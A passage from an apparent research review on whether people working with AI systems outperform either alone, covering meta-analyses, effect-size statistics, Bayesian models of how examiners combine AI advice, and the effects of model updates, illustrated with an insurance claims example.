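The lower bound was 60.5% on the first problem, 30.2% on the second and 35.9% on the third. The average gain per person was clearly positive only on the first problem. On the second it was −0.012, although the estimate is compatible with zero. So on the second problem, at least 30% of people may have done better with the model than either they or the model did alone, even though people on average did not.

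These results are encouraging, but each group had only about 20 people on each problem. The widest gap between two small samples tends to be above zero by chance, so the lower figures are less reliable than they look. The people working "alone" also still had the formula's advice, so the experiment measured what the language model added to an existing tool. A union could learn from the bound that at least a third of examiners benefit, but not which ones, or how the rest fared.

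An easier method is to have people answer each case first and revise their answer after seeing the AI's, as Li and Steyvers did. The tester can then count the people whose revised answers scored higher than both their first answers and the AI's. This works for separate claims but not for a series of decisions where each affects the next. Because people answer before seeing the AI's answer, the result also may not carry over to an office where the AI's recommendation appears first.

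### Four objections to complementarity as a standard

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) argues on four grounds that complementarity should not be the gold standard for people working with AI.

Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to differences in what the person and the AI know and can do. Ferrario and his co-authors' first objection is that this theory is too general, because it does not explain how the two answers are compared, reconciled and combined into one. Without such an explanation, a certifier who sees a gain on motor claims has only weak grounds for expecting a gain on medical ones.

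They also object that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, once the correct answers are known, so an examiner cannot use it to decide whether to rely on the AI or on their own judgment for a difficult claim. This matters less for a certificate, which reports a past test. But the same objection applies to stability, which a certificate does depend on, because nobody knows how long a measured gain will last as developers update the model and users learn.

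The third objection is that the measure covers only accuracy, and only relative to the team's two members. If an examiner gets 40 of the 100 claims right, the program gets 45 and the two together get 50, they achieve CTP even though 50 is no better than chance. If the AI makes no errors, no team can do better, so an examiner who sensibly accepts all its answers will decide every claim correctly and still not achieve CTP. An overall gain in accuracy can also hide worse decisions for one group of customers, and it does not show whether the insurer can explain a refusal.

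The last objection is about size and cost. In the office where each claim takes 16 minutes, an examiner needs about 27 hours for 100 claims. At a score of 88, the insurer gets three more correct decisions for that time than the program would have made alone, or one for every nine hours of work. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost:

net gain = complementarity gain − λ × cost

λ is the smallest improvement an institution requires for each unit of cost. A hospital and an insurer might reasonably choose different values, so a claim that a team is efficient means little unless it includes the value of λ used.

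They answer all four objections by changing what complementarity is used for. They start from computational reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which people are justified in accepting a computed result if a reliable process produced it. On this view, a record of complementarity is evidence that a person and an AI form such a process, but it doesn't define reliability. Other evidence includes whether the method meets the standards of its field, and whether the organisation trains its users, monitors errors and controls updates.

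This handles the awkward cases well. The examiner who defers to a perfect AI is part of a reliable process, even though there is no complementarity. The pair who score 50 have complementarity but are not reliable. Ferrario and colleagues also describe a forensic examiner who compares voice recordings using a software tool. The examiner and the tool nearly always agree, and getting a slightly better joint result would delay court cases. The laboratory is trustworthy mainly because it uses the tool only under tested conditions and has colleagues review the work.

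Under this reply, the certifier loses a simple pass mark, because reliability comes in degrees and different institutions may weigh the evidence differently. Ferrario and his co-authors accept this and advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal requirement, since companies would then optimise for one yes-or-no result. But an augmentation certificate can report a gain without settling whether the process is reliable overall. If it also reports the team's actual score, the results for different groups of customers and the time taken, it would deal with much of the third and fourth objections.

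### Which measure fits which claim

| What the seller or buyer claims | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Examiners decide better with the program | Augmentation gain |
| The examiner improves on the program's own decisions | Complementarity gain, where the program is the better of the two |
| The office makes good use of what both know | Share of the potential realised |
| Most examiners benefit | Each examiner's gain, or a bound on the share who gain |
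| The decisions are good | The team's score itself |

The augmentation gain fits the ordinary claim that a system makes people better at their work. Hemmer and colleagues similarly describe "intelligence augmentation" as using machines to assist people, which does not require the team to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. A system can augment its users in this sense even if its complementarity gain is negative. In most experiments so far, the team did better than the person alone but not better than the AI alone.

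The complementarity gain matters when automation is a real alternative. A regulator who wants to know whether the examiner adds anything needs the program's score when it works alone, which the augmentation gain leaves out. If the law requires a person to decide each claim, or the AI cannot do the whole task by itself, the comparison with the AI alone matters less. An examiner who slightly lowers accuracy may also be worth keeping for other reasons, such as having someone who is accountable when a claim is refused.

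Neither gain measures whether examiners keep their skill or whether insurers will employ them. The better model in the example has an augmentation gain of 13, the largest of any version, and its developer would naturally advertise that figure. But an insurer that also saw the scores of 96 and 93 would have a reason to stop employing examiners.

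## What experiments on human–AI teams have found

On average, people do better with an AI than without it, but worse than the better of the two does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis that pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, giving more weight to the more precise results. Most of these experiments used older, non-generative AI, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

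The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report the same pattern as of 26 October 2026, from a set of studies that hardly overlaps with the first.

| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | *AutoAnalysis*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI tested | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team against person alone | *g* = 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), 370 effects | *g* = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), 1,955 effects |
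| Team against the better of the two | *g* = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), 370 effects | *g* = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), 171 effects |

The first comparison is the augmentation gain and the second is the complementarity gain, which both papers call "synergy". The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

The experiments measured things as different as accuracy, speed and the quality of writing. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores:

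*g* = *J* × (average with the AI − average without it) / standard deviation

*J* is a correction factor slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. When a lower score is better, as with errors, the sign is reversed.

Suppose examiners working alone average 80 correct out of 100 insurance claims, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.53 then means examiners with the program average about 85. If scores follow a bell curve, the average examiner with the program does better than about 70% of examiners without it. But if the examiners' scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 5, the same gain of about five claims would give a *g* of more than 1. Hedges' *g* is useful for pooling experiments, but a buyer reading a certificate would need to know how many more claims examiners get right with the program.

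### A meta-analysis that updates itself

AI agents do nearly all the work in *AutoAnalysis*. In June 2026, the researchers gave them a starting list of 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. In each cycle, a search agent collects every paper that cites, or is cited by, an included study. Newly included papers become starting points for the next cycle. By late October the search had produced 15,495 records. A screening agent kept 2,403 of them based on titles and abstracts, and a reviewing agent kept 420 after looking for the full papers. Another step extracts the averages, standard deviations and group sizes, and the pooled results are then recalculated. Because these results can change with each cycle, a developer who quotes one should give its date.

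OpenAI models do the screening, reviewing and extraction, and an Anthropic model audits a random sample of 30 papers at each stage. The auditor's decisions matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and the audit found no wrong averages, standard deviations or group sizes. Finding none in a sample of 30 is reassuring, but up to about 10% of papers could still contain such errors. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and call for larger independent audits.

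The direction of both results looks solid, but their size is less certain. When the researchers removed outlying experiments, the augmentation gain fell from 0.53 to 0.45 and the complementarity loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. Smaller experiments also reported larger augmentation gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. A standard test for missing studies found none, but the researchers say this is not conclusive.

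The paper does not list the models used in the 420 studies. It includes only peer-reviewed studies, and peer review takes months, so few of them can have tested models released in 2026.

### Most experiments never test the AI alone

Only 171 of the 1,955 effects (about 9%) came with a score for the AI working alone, which is needed to tell whether the person and the AI together did better than the AI would have done alone. Those 171 effects come from 54 experiments, while 451 experiments contributed to the augmentation result.

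The 54 experiments may also be unusual, because researchers can score an AI alone only on a task that it can complete alone, and those tasks are the easiest to automate. The average loss of 0.35 therefore doesn't apply to work that neither the person nor the AI could do without the other. The loss is probably also slightly too large, because the better of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck, which makes the standard a little too high.

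Adding the two averages does not show that AI alone beats people alone by 0.88, because the averages describe different sets of experiments.

### What heterogeneity means for a label

The results differ widely from one experiment to the next. Statisticians call this heterogeneity, and measure it with I², the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between situations and not chance:

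I² = real variance / (real variance + chance variance)

In *AutoAnalysis*, I² was 92.9% for the augmentation gain and 93.8% for the complementarity gain. In the 2024 meta-analysis, the figures were 93.8% and 97.7%.

I² can be high even when the real effects are close together. If every experiment were enormous, chance variance would be tiny, and even trivial real differences would push I² above 90%. If a typical comparison had 50 people in each of two groups, chance alone would give the effects a variance of about 0.04. An I² of 92.9% would then mean that the real variance was about 13 times as large, so the real effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 around their average of 0.53.

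If those real effects followed a bell curve, the AI would make people perform worse in about 24% of the situations studied, even though the average effect is positive. With 100 people in each group, the share would be about 15%. The same calculation for the complementarity gain suggests that the team would beat both the person alone and the AI alone in a quarter to a third of situations, even though the average gain is negative.

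These shares depend on assumed group sizes, but they show why an average is a weak basis for a label meant to hold everywhere. A certifier who labelled every generative AI system "augmenting" because *g* is 0.53 could be wrong in one case in every four to seven, and one who ruled out complementarity because *g* is −0.35 would be wrong even more often. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the heterogeneity limits what their averages imply for any particular application.

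A label would be easier to defend if someone could predict which situations produce gains. Both meta-analyses tested for moderators, which are features of an experiment that go with larger or smaller effects.

### Who was stronger, what the task was, and how the AI helped

In the 2024 results, the complementarity gain depended most clearly on whether the person or the AI did better alone. It averaged 0.46 when the person was stronger and −0.54 when the AI was stronger. The experiment on fake hotel reviews described earlier, where the AI was stronger, also had people identify birds with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. On the bird task, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 90%.

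Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation is probably simply that a stronger AI leaves fewer errors to correct, as with the improved claims program.

The augmentation gain follows the opposite pattern. In both meta-analyses, people improved more over working alone when the AI was stronger than they were. Newer models are therefore likely to raise augmentation gains and make complementarity gains harder to achieve. The change in the average complementarity gain from −0.23 to −0.35 is consistent with this, but it does not establish a trend because the confidence intervals overlap and the studies differ in many ways.

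The type of task also mattered in the 2024 analysis. The complementarity gain averaged −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effects came from creative tasks, so the 0.19 could be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was too large to dismiss as chance. *AutoAnalysis* suggests that the type of task may matter partly because it affects whether people or the AI are stronger. The AI alone did much better than people alone on decision tasks, while the two were closer on creative tasks. Examining insurance claims with an accurate program has both features that went with losses, since it is a decision task and the AI is stronger than the person.

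The evidence on how the AI should help is weaker, and has changed between the two studies:

- **Explanations.** In 2024 it made no clear difference whether the AI explained its answers. In *AutoAnalysis*, people improved more on their own performance when it did.
- **Division of labour.** In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 study, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains of both kinds where there was some division of labour.

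Vaccaro and colleagues treat these newer patterns as ideas for future experiments. They tested each moderator separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the patterns may be due to chance or to other features of the same experiments. Dividing the work also makes it harder to say whether the system augments people. If the claims program checks the invoices while the examiner decides whether the policy covers the damage, the two may do better together, but the insurer has automated invoice checking.

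### Feedback on outcomes

Most experiments give people little chance to learn when they can rely on the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) checked the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis for opportunities to learn this. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave participants feedback on outcomes.

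Those ten tended to report better results. The average complementarity gain was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero and the evidence that they differ from each other is weak. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with an average of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reading is that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing unless people can find out afterwards that it was wrong.

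But this is a correlation between studies. None of the 74 assigned feedback to participants at random, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis while allowing for each of the moderators from 2024, one at a time, and the direction of the result held. That rules out some alternatives, but the 24 effects with both explanations and feedback are too few to support much more analysis. The experiments are also the same ones from 2020 to 2023, so the result has yet to be tested on current models.

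If feedback helps, laboratory experiments may understate what experienced users can achieve, because a claims examiner sees thousands of cases instead of 30. But feedback in the laboratory is immediate and always correct. An examiner who wrongly refuses a claim may hear about it months later, after an appeal, and one who wrongly pays a claim may never find out. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

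### A separate skill of working with AI

Some people get much more out of an AI than others do. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) studied these differences in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, using data that Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had collected for *ChatBench*. In the main analysis, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of two 2024 models, assigned at random: OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both now far behind the best models.

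After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people gained 24 percentage points from GPT-4o and 16 from Llama. They then asked whether one skill could explain how well people did in both conditions. Their model gives each person two:

- alone: P(correct) = σ(θ − β)
- with the AI: P(correct) = σ(κ − β − γ)

Here θ is the person's skill alone and κ is their skill with the AI. β is the question's difficulty and γ is the change in that difficulty when an AI is available. The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The version with two skills was clearly better than a version with one at predicting answers not used to fit the model.

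Skill at working alone and skill at working with the AI had a correlation of only 0.34. However, three questions are too few to measure solo skill well, and the correlation was 0.64 among people who answered six questions alone. The skills appear to be distinct, but how distinct is uncertain. An insurer that chose examiners by their solo scores might not get the ones who work best with the program. People with low solo skill gained the most, and differences between people shrank, partly because the strongest had little room to improve.

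Riedl and Weidmann also used a language model to rate how well each person's messages took account of what the chatbot knew and needed to be told. People with higher ratings did better with the AI, but not clearly better when working alone. Understanding the AI's point of view may help people work with it, but the ratings are based on the same messages that produced the AI's answers, so they may partly reflect how well the questions were written.

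### Two meanings of "synergy"

Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as the improvement that comes from the joint process and that neither the person nor the AI accounts for alone. But their headline figures of 16 to 24 points are gains over the person working alone, so they are augmentation gains. Vaccaro and colleagues use "synergy" only when the team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The two papers' headline figures therefore measure different things, though a reader could easily think that one paper found the synergy that the other failed to find.

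Whether the people in this experiment also did better than GPT-4o depends on how one tests GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues scored it in two ways. In one, it could reply only with the letter of an answer. In the other, it could write freely, as it would for a user, and reason its way to an answer. Weighting their results for each subject by the number of questions gives these overall scores:

| How GPT-4o answered when alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Complementarity gain |
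|---|---|---|---|
| One letter only | 71% | 78% | +7 points |
| Free text | 87% | 78% | −9 points |

Riedl and Weidmann use the 71% figure when they report that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. The free-text figure is the fairer comparison, because people in the experiment also used a chatbot that could write freely. With that figure, the experiment fits the pattern in the meta-analyses. A seller who wanted to advertise complementarity could make it appear by restricting how the AI answers in the solo test.

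People did worse than GPT-4o mainly because of how they asked. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right in free text. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of them. People could not copy and paste the question, and they often left out something important when they rephrased it. A program that reads the claim file directly would avoid this problem. The radiologists described earlier had a different one, since they saw the AI's answer and too often rejected it.

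Riedl and Weidmann have some evidence that people gain more from working with an AI than from copying it. They report that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, but they identified those questions with the letter-only test, so GPT-4o could probably have solved many of them in free text. A second analysis avoids this problem by using the free-text scores. On questions that both the person and the AI would probably get wrong alone, people with an AI scored 4.6 points higher (range 0.9 to 8.1) than they would have by always following the more accurate of the two. This shows complementarity, though the gain is modest and confined to hard questions.

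Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which 1,621 people judged reviews or answered logic questions. Some worked alone, and others saw the answer of a simpler AI that could not hold a conversation. On all three tasks, people with the AI scored higher on average than either people or the AI alone. But on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people without it. On the logic test, they beat the better of the two by about 4 points, but the test had only 20 questions. When Riedl and Weidmann treated these as a sample of all the logic questions the experimenters could have asked, the lead could have been anywhere from −2 to 10 points. We can therefore learn little about a task from a test with too few cases, even if it has hundreds of participants.

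### Clinicians working with language models

The pooled evidence on human–AI teams in medicine is still thin. For *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to 28 June 2025 and found ten that met their criteria. The models in those studies are therefore at least 17 months old, and most are probably older.

Wang and colleagues could pool two of the studies on overall scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions. Clinicians with a language model scored an average of 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians without one (confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, was −32 to +41 points. Much of that width comes from having only two studies, but a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system needs the prediction interval more than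 the average. The results for diagnostic accuracy alone were too imprecise to show whether the models helped, and the models did not save time overall.

Clinical documents improved in quality with AI, but about 26% to 36% contained factual errors, depending on the study. A test that scored only writing quality would have missed these errors. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using the AI did not always outperform it.

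Individual trials can report far better results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. On one rare disease, 85% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. The students had a lot to gain, so the result is weak evidence of how much a model would help experienced rheumatologists. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* notes that early randomised trials of language models as diagnostic aids for clinicians have produced conflicting results.

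*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a broader review of 52 clinical studies, also found that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones, and that clinicians with AI rarely achieved full complementarity. Clinicians gained more when they saw the AI's output together with the case than when they had to make their own judgment first. But in the experiment by Chang and colleagues, people with GPT-4o scored about 78% whether or not they had to answer first. It is therefore unclear whether the insurer helps or hinders its examiners by making them record a view before they see the recommendation.

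## Whether augmentation belongs to the system or to its use

The experiments make it hard to label a product as augmenting people. Some people get far more out of a chatbot than others, and the same interface with an equally accurate AI produced complementarity on pictures of birds but not on hotel reviews. If the effect can change while the system stays the same, the label may not describe the system.

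### Mass, height and solubility

A description can be true of a thing in different ways. A brick's mass is an intrinsic property because it depends on the brick alone. "Taller than Anna" describes a relation, so it can stop being true of Ben if Anna grows, even if he stays the same. Solubility is a disposition, meaning it describes what would happen under stated conditions. Salt in a sealed jar is soluble in water even though it is not dissolving. Chemists can measure its solubility, which is about 360 grams per litre in water at room temperature and close to zero in cooking oil.

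The argument that augmentation is a relation goes like this:

1. A system augments a person's performance if the person does better with it than without it.
2. Two people can use identical copies of a system on the same task, and one can do better with it while the other does worse.
3. Identical copies have the same intrinsic properties.
4. Augmentation is therefore not intrinsic to the system. It is a relation between a system, a person, a task and a way of working.
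5. A label on the system alone leaves out the person, the task and the way of working.
6. Therefore no label on the system alone can truthfully call it augmenting.

Someone could accept the first five steps and still reject the conclusion. "Salt is soluble" leaves out the solvent and the temperature, but it is true because everyone knows which conditions are meant. A certificate could include its conditions, for example by stating that examiners with a year's experience, handling up to 30 motor claims a day, get five more claims in 100 right with the program than without it. That would be a statement about the program, and it could be true of a copy that nobody had installed yet. Medicines regulators do much the same when they approve a drug for certain patients at a certain dose, even though it might harm someone else.

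This reply depends on the conditions being specific. A program that is right 55% of the time would help a person who was guessing, so almost any AI "can augment" somebody. The conditions also have to last. Water is much the same in every kitchen, but examiners differ between offices and change with practice. In that respect, augmentation is more like a key's power to open a door, which a locksmith can end by changing the lock without touching the key. (Robot safety standards, which face a similar problem, speak of a "collaborative application".)

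### What the AI adds and what misuse costs

Nobody could list every condition that affects the gain, so a certifier needs to know which ones matter most. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* offers a short list, based on a mathematical model. Suppose an examiner has to estimate a repair bill and the claims program offers an estimate of its own. The model splits the augmentation gain into two parts:

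augmentation gain = value of the AI's information beyond what the person knows − penalty for misusing it

The value is the reduction in error that a perfect reasoner would get from adding the AI's estimate to the examiner's information. The penalty is the extra error caused by the examiner's imperfect reasoning. If the penalty is larger than the value, the examiner does worse with the program than without it. The equation is exact for squared error and some related measures, but not for a count of right and wrong decisions.

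Even the value depends on the person as well as the AI. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient the other hasn't assessed, the patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83%. When treatment requires a high probability of illness, an AI that is nearly useless alone can be very valuable to this doctor. An equally accurate AI that relied on the same evidence as the doctor would add almost nothing.

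In the model, the overlap λ measures this redundancy as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. It ranges from 0, when everything the AI contributes is new to the person, to 1, when none of it is.

The person in the model makes one particular mistake, called correlation neglect, which is to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own. If the examiner and the program have both allowed for the car's age, the examiner takes their agreement as confirmation and counts the same evidence twice. The examiner's expected squared error with the program is then

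loss with the AI = 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

The letters stand for precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so higher is better. *p* is the precision of what anyone would guess before looking at the claim, *h* that of the examiner's own information, and *a* that of the AI's. The term 1/*T* is the loss if the sources were independent, and the other term is the loss added by their overlap. The examiner alone has a loss of 1/(*p* + *h*), and the AI alone has a loss of 1/(*p* + *a*).

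Comparing these losses gives two thresholds. The examiner does better with the AI than without it if

*a* > (*p* + *h*)(2λ − 1)

If less than half of the AI's information is redundant, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps, however weak. The AI does better alone than the examiner does with it if

*a* > [*h* − 2λ*p* + √((*h* − 2λ*p*)² + 8λ*h*(*p* + *h*))] / 4λ

With *p* = 1, *h* = 1 and λ = 0.67, the thresholds are 0.68 and about 1.10, and complementarity occurs between them. Below 0.68 the examiner would do better to ignore the program, and above 1.10 the insurer would get better estimates by leaving the examiner out.

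### One program, two examiners

Now suppose this examiner is new and an experienced colleague has twice the precision (*h* = 2) and the same overlap. The table gives the losses with three versions of the program, where lower is better.

| AI's precision | AI alone | New examiner with the AI (0.500 alone) | Experienced examiner with the AI (0.333 alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.340 |
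| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.336 |
| 1.3 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.327 |

The version with a precision of 0.9 helps the new examiner, who does better with it than either the examiner or the AI does alone. It slightly harms the experienced examiner, whose loss rises from 0.333 to 0.336. The AI's information lowers the new examiner's loss by 0.038, but misuse raises it by 0.026. The experienced examiner has less to learn from the AI, so its information lowers their loss by only 0.013, while misuse raises it by 0.015.

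These effects are small. If repair bills vary around their average with a standard deviation of $1,000, the new examiner's typical error falls from $707 to $699 and the experienced examiner's rises from $577 to $579. But the example favors the program, because someone who knows more about repairs probably also knows more of what the program knows. If the experienced examiner's overlap were 0.8, the loss with the program would be 0.351.

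The model therefore supports the premise that one system can help one person and harm another. It shows that this is possible with an ordinary error in reasoning, but not that it is common.

### Do people reason like the model's examiner?

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) later tested an extended version of their model on the part of the ChatBench data in which people answered alone before consulting GPT-4o or Llama, covering 315 people and 389 exam questions. Complete correlation neglect did not fit the data. Distrust was the larger problem, since people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The overlap was also low, at about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama.

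Distrust gives some protection, because someone who gives the AI little weight also gives little weight to the evidence they count twice. In the extended version, a person with the measured level of trust who ignored the overlap entirely would be harmed only if the overlap exceeded about 0.86. This harm is therefore unlikely for the experienced examiner on exam questions. It is more plausible at an insurer, where the examiner and the program read the same file, but the insurer would have to measure the overlap to find out.

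One result supports the view that augmentation belongs largely to the system. People used the two AIs in much the same way, and Kong and colleagues attribute about 93% of the difference in gain to the AIs' capability. A ranking of AIs by how much they help may therefore hold across groups of users, even if the size of the gain varies.

The data fit less well with another assumption, that overlap depends on the field of work and stays roughly constant as AI improves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* derives this by assuming that better models draw more information at random from the same pool. But the overlap differed between the two AIs, and it ranged from about 0.20 in mathematics to almost nothing in moral reasoning. It can also change if the AI gains access to a new kind of data or if people change what they look at. If the insurer gave the program photographs that only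 examiners had seen before, the program would become both more accurate and more redundant with the examiners.

The model also assumes that the examiner never learns. If the AI improves enough, it always does better alone than with such an examiner. An examiner who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than either does alone. The program with a precision of 0.9 would then reduce the experienced examiner's loss by 0.013 instead of raising it by 0.002. It therefore augments this examiner only if the examiner has learned what the program already takes into account.

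Experiments suggest that people learn, but only under some conditions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five hard reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept the advice of a consistently right model 67% of the time and that of a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, so they had not learned to tell the two apart. People who use an AI at work for months may notice more than participants did in five conversations. But where nobody finds out which claims were decided wrongly, an examiner who never learns is a fair approximation.

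Even people who learn how accurate an AI is may learn slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants revised their beliefs about an AI's accuracy in the right direction, but only half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. A gain measured in a user's first week could therefore be quite different from the gain after a year.

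### Updates

An update can change which arrangement is best, and the change can differ from person to person. When the program's precision rises from 0.9 to 1.3, it starts to help the experienced examiner, and the two together do better than either alone. The new examiner's estimates with the program also improve, but they are now worse than the program's own. A certificate of complementarity issued for the old version would have been right only about the new examiner, and after the update it would be right only about the experienced one.

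The model treats an update as an increase in precision, but real updates also change which cases the AI gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game in which people sorted 150 objects as defective or not. For each object, a player could accept the AI's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its answer would break even on average. Players could earn money only by learning where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

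Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. Players did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error, but otherwise they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate AI, at least until they learned the new pattern of errors.

The payoffs explain why. A player who knew exactly where the old AI failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose that all the new AI's errors fell on objects where this player had learned to trust the AI. The player would keep paying for answers on the 20% of objects where the old AI failed, accept 65% that were right and 15% that were wrong, and earn an average of 0.2 cents. A player who knew nothing about either AI's errors and accepted every answer from the new one would earn more, an average of 1 cent.

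Bansal and colleagues measure the disruption with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. When they retrained simple models on 5,000 examples instead of 200, the scores ranged from 40% to 76%, even though every retrained model was better overall. A developer can compute this score without involving users and can train a model to avoid new errors, often with little loss of accuracy. It would be sensible to report the score with any update to a certified system.

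The problem should shrink as models approach perfect accuracy, because they have little room for new errors. An update that takes the claims program from 85 correct decisions in 100 to 96 can introduce errors in at most four of the original 85, so its compatibility is at least 95%. An update from 80 to 85, as in the game, could introduce errors in 15 of the original 80. But when errors are rare, users have fewer chances to learn where they occur.

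Users can also adapt in ways that make an update more valuable. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing instructions for an image generator. Some used OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and others its successor, DALL-E 3, both now old. People with the newer model produced closer copies. Running the instructions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of the improvement. The rest came from people writing differently once they saw what the new model could do.

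A third group used DALL-E 3 with a language model that silently rewrote their instructions, and the rewriting removed 58% of the improvement. Both versions of the product used the same image model, so a certificate for that model would have covered both, even though one helped people much less. A test that replayed old instructions would have missed about half of what users gained. To measure how an update affects users, a tester has to let them use it.

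### Why no rule for combining answers is always safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no workflow rule a developer might choose, such as telling examiners to follow whichever party is more confident, can be guaranteed to protect users whoever they are.

Peng and his co-authors consider yes-or-no decisions in which the person and the AI each give a calibrated probability. "Calibrated" means, for example, that 60% of the claims given a 60% chance of being valid are valid. A rule turns the two probabilities into a decision. They call a rule reliable if it does no worse than the less accurate of the two in any possible setting. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except where the other is completely certain.

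A contrived set of 100 claims illustrates the difficulty:

| Number of claims | Program's probability that the claim is valid | Examiner's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 20% | Invalid |
| 15 | 20% | 60% | Valid |
| 15 | 60% | 20% | Valid |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | Invalid |

The program and the examiner are both calibrated. Each gives 75 claims a 20% chance of being valid, and 15 of those are valid. Each gives the other 25 claims a 60% chance, and 15 of those are valid. Working alone, each decides 75 of the 100 claims correctly. If the office averages their probabilities, or follows whichever is more confident, it refuses the 30 valid claims on which they disagree and decides only 60 correctly. Paying the claims on which they disagree and refusing the rest would get all 100 right, but nobody could know that without data on how both judge the same claims.

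The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on how good each party is alone, even when both know their own limits. It does not show that averaging usually fails, and real claims are unlikely to follow this pattern. It also covers only rules that use the two probabilities, whereas an examiner can read the program's reasons. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around it. The two parties can make their predictions independently, which is hard to ensure when they study the same evidence, or data can be collected on their joint behaviour. A more modest option is to give one party the decision and let the other overrule only obvious errors.

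*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* reaches a related result for people who do not know how good the AI is. Suppose they know only that its estimates have at least some minimum relationship to the truth. If its errors tend to run in the opposite direction to theirs, they can give it a small weight and be sure of improving on average. If the errors run in the same direction, a guaranteed improvement requires

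shared error < minimum relationship between the AI and the truth × share of the person's variation that is noise

The right-hand side of the condition shrinks as people become more accurate, so the condition is easiest to meet where the person is weak and the AI is strong. This is also where the case for automation is best.

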